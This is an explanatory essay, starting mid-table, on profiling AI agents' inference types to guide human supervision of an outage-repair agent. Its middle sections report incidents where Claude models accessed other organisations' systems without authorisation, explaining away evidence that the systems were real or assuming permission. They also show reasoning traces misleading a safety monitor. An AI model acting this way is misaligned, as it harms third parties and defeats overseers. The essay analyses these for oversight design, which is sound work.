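| Deductive | Valid form and true premises | Invalid form or a false premise |
| Inductive | An adequate sample and the right comparison group | A biased sample, or neglect of base rates |
| Abductive | Covers the evidence, is simple and beats its rivals | A just-so story, or fixation on one hypothesis |
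| Analogical | Matching relations and no important differences | Surface similarity |

Their main example is the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons score higher in maths. They split this into three claims. They would accept that these pupils score higher if the data support it. They defer judgement on whether lessons would raise scores, because richer families may both pay for lessons and help with maths, and they say a randomised trial would provide the missing evidence. They reject the funding conclusion as it stands because it depends on the unproven causal claim.

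Deferring is probably the most useful verdict for the shop. A record of the agent's diagnosis would list the address file's contents as missing evidence. The agent could then get permission to read the file but not yet to edit it. In another of Chang and Chang's examples, a forecast gives a rescue boat a 92% chance of getting through a flooded channel, but the forecasting model has little basis for predictions in such conditions. The system holds the boat back and sends a drone, which finds the channel blocked.

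The right label can still be unclear. The agent's claim about the repair is deductive if the database's rules are among the premises, but Chang and Chang would also treat it as causal, because it concerns what an action would change.

TRACE is a proposal from July 2026. The figures in its flood example are invented, and the researchers leave to future work a closed-loop evaluation, in which agents would act with and without the records. They say it would count against the design if an agent with the records did no better than an identical agent without them. They say the same of low agreement between the system and people about the types, since the later tests would then apply the wrong standards. They also acknowledge that checking a record doesn't establish whether its contents are true, so an agent that invented evidence could pass every test.

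### Do labels on a trace predict correct answers?

Labels would be useful to a supervisor if they showed which answers were likely to be wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o mark whether each trace contained behaviours such as planning, self-correction and hypothesis testing. For each behaviour, they calculated

lift = P(correct, if present) − P(correct, if absent)

For text-only models, traces whose confidence matched the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for other traces, a lift of 79.6 points. The lift was 1.0 point for hypothesis testing and −13.9 points for expressing uncertainty.

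GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled each trace, and a judge who knows that an answer is wrong will readily call the reasoning overconfident. Nyandwi and colleagues also compared traces on the same mathematics problems and still found a lift of 31 points for a small reasoning model, so the result isn't only due to some questions being easier. But the judge knew the answers there too, so neither result shows that the label would work as well as an alarm during a live outage, when the supervisor doesn't have the correct answer.

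The study also can't show whether labelling inference types would help. Its labels for text-only models combine deduction and induction under "logical reasoning" and omit abduction. The closest label to abduction is hypothesis testing, and its lift of almost zero suggests that writing about several possible causes is a poor sign that a model has found the right one. Supervisors should therefore ask for a test result rather than a written discussion of alternatives.

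Asking a model to hedge more could make its answers worse. When Nyandwi and colleagues told a small reasoning model to express doubt at every step, its score on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions fell from 58.4% to 46.3%.

### Evidence that a model explained away

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

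Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as pointing to real systems in only about 1% of its steps. It sometimes took signs that the systems were real as proof of an unusually elaborate simulation.

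This looks like a failure of abduction. The model had two explanations for what it saw, and it stretched the first to fit new observations without ever running a systematic test to tell them apart. But this is an interpretation, and Anthropic's own terms are "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

Other results suggest that a better diagnosis would not have been enough. When Anthropic reran one moment with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model wrote that they might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, as often as before. It mostly stopped only when it was told unambiguously that it was on the real internet.

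In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made little difference, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model went ahead from about 69% to 23%. A supervisor who looked only at inference types would have missed this problem, so the shop's agent needs a permission check before it edits anything.

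The contrast between 79% and 1% also suggests that profiles can mislead, since a test made of separate questions would have given Mythos 5 a good score for recognising real systems. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas during the incident the model had to raise the question itself. But when Anthropic paused the incident at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, the model acknowledged that they might much less often as the task went on.

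Anthropic also found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Errors in a long task can therefore build on each other, and multiplying scores from separate questions may badly overestimate the chance of success.

In a simulated version of the scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5.

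### Deciding what to review

A profile could help the shop decide which step its engineers should check. Suppose an engineer has time to check only one conclusion per outage and corrects 80% of the errors at that step. With the invented scores and independent errors, checking the diagnosis raises the success rate from 45.6% to 69.9%. Checking the generalisation raises it to 54.7%, and checking the deduction to 47.5%.

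The best choice also depends on how well people spot each kind of error. If the engineer would catch fewer than 30% of the wrong diagnoses, perhaps because the agent's explanations are plausible, checking the generalisation would help more. To measure this, the shop would have to give its engineers some wrong diagnoses and count how many they catch.

A second model could do the checking more cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes. If two models each diagnose 60% of outages correctly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 16% of the time. If they fail on the same outages, both will be wrong 40% of the time, and the shop will learn nothing from their agreement. Chang and Chang warn that models trained on overlapping text are likely to share errors.

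The profile could also determine which steps an agent must support with evidence. An agent that is strong at deduction and weak at abduction could calculate the effects of a repair without supervision, but would have to show an engineer the emptied address list before editing it. Gathering this evidence carries little risk, since reading a file changes nothing.

Thresholds should depend on the agent's weakest type of inference among those the task requires. If the shop will let an agent act alone only when it fixes at least 80% of outages, an agent with an abductive score of 60% can't qualify by improving at anything else, unless it recovers from wrong diagnoses or chooses repairs that work even when the diagnosis is wrong. If a fix takes three equally reliable steps with independent errors, each step needs a score of about 93% to reach 80% overall. But if an engineer always makes the diagnosis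 and the agent only carries out the repair, the agent's abductive score hardly matters.

### When the trace misleads the supervisor

Oversight is harder if the supervisor has to rely on what the agent writes. In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

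Written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested one on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A program that labelled and checked inferences by reading the same reasoning might have made the same mistake. Supervisors can reduce this risk by checking the diagnosis against the logs and the address file before reading the agent's argument for it.

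The checker's mistakes also add up over a long task. If its mistakes were independent, a checker as accurate as ARCHE's panel, at 88%, would misjudge at least one step in about a third of three-step tasks and 92% of twenty-step tasks. Engineers would soon ignore its alarms, so it would make more sense to check only the few conclusions that lead directly to an action.

### Testing the whole task

The shop could skip the profile and run the agent on 200 simulated outages. If the agent fixed 91 of them, the shop could estimate its success rate at 45.5%, give or take 7 points, without labelling any steps or assuming that errors are independent. The estimate would also include recoveries and lucky repairs. That is better evidence for deciding whether to deploy this agent on similar outages than the product of three scores from other tests. Burnell and colleagues, whose DeepMind framework is built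 around profiles, likewise say that profiles can't replace tests of the task a system is deployed for.

However, the usefulness of a whole-task test depends on which situations it includes. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but never on a security exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. The shop's simulated outages might also leave out the kind of fault that occurs next.

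The shop also wouldn't know from its test alone why the agent failed 109 times. If most of the failures came from wrong diagnoses, the shop could require evidence for the agent's diagnoses or look for a model that is better at abduction. To check whether they did, it could give the agent the correct diagnosis in half of the simulated outages and see how much its success rate rises. This measures abduction within the task the agent will have to do, and doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its reasoning.
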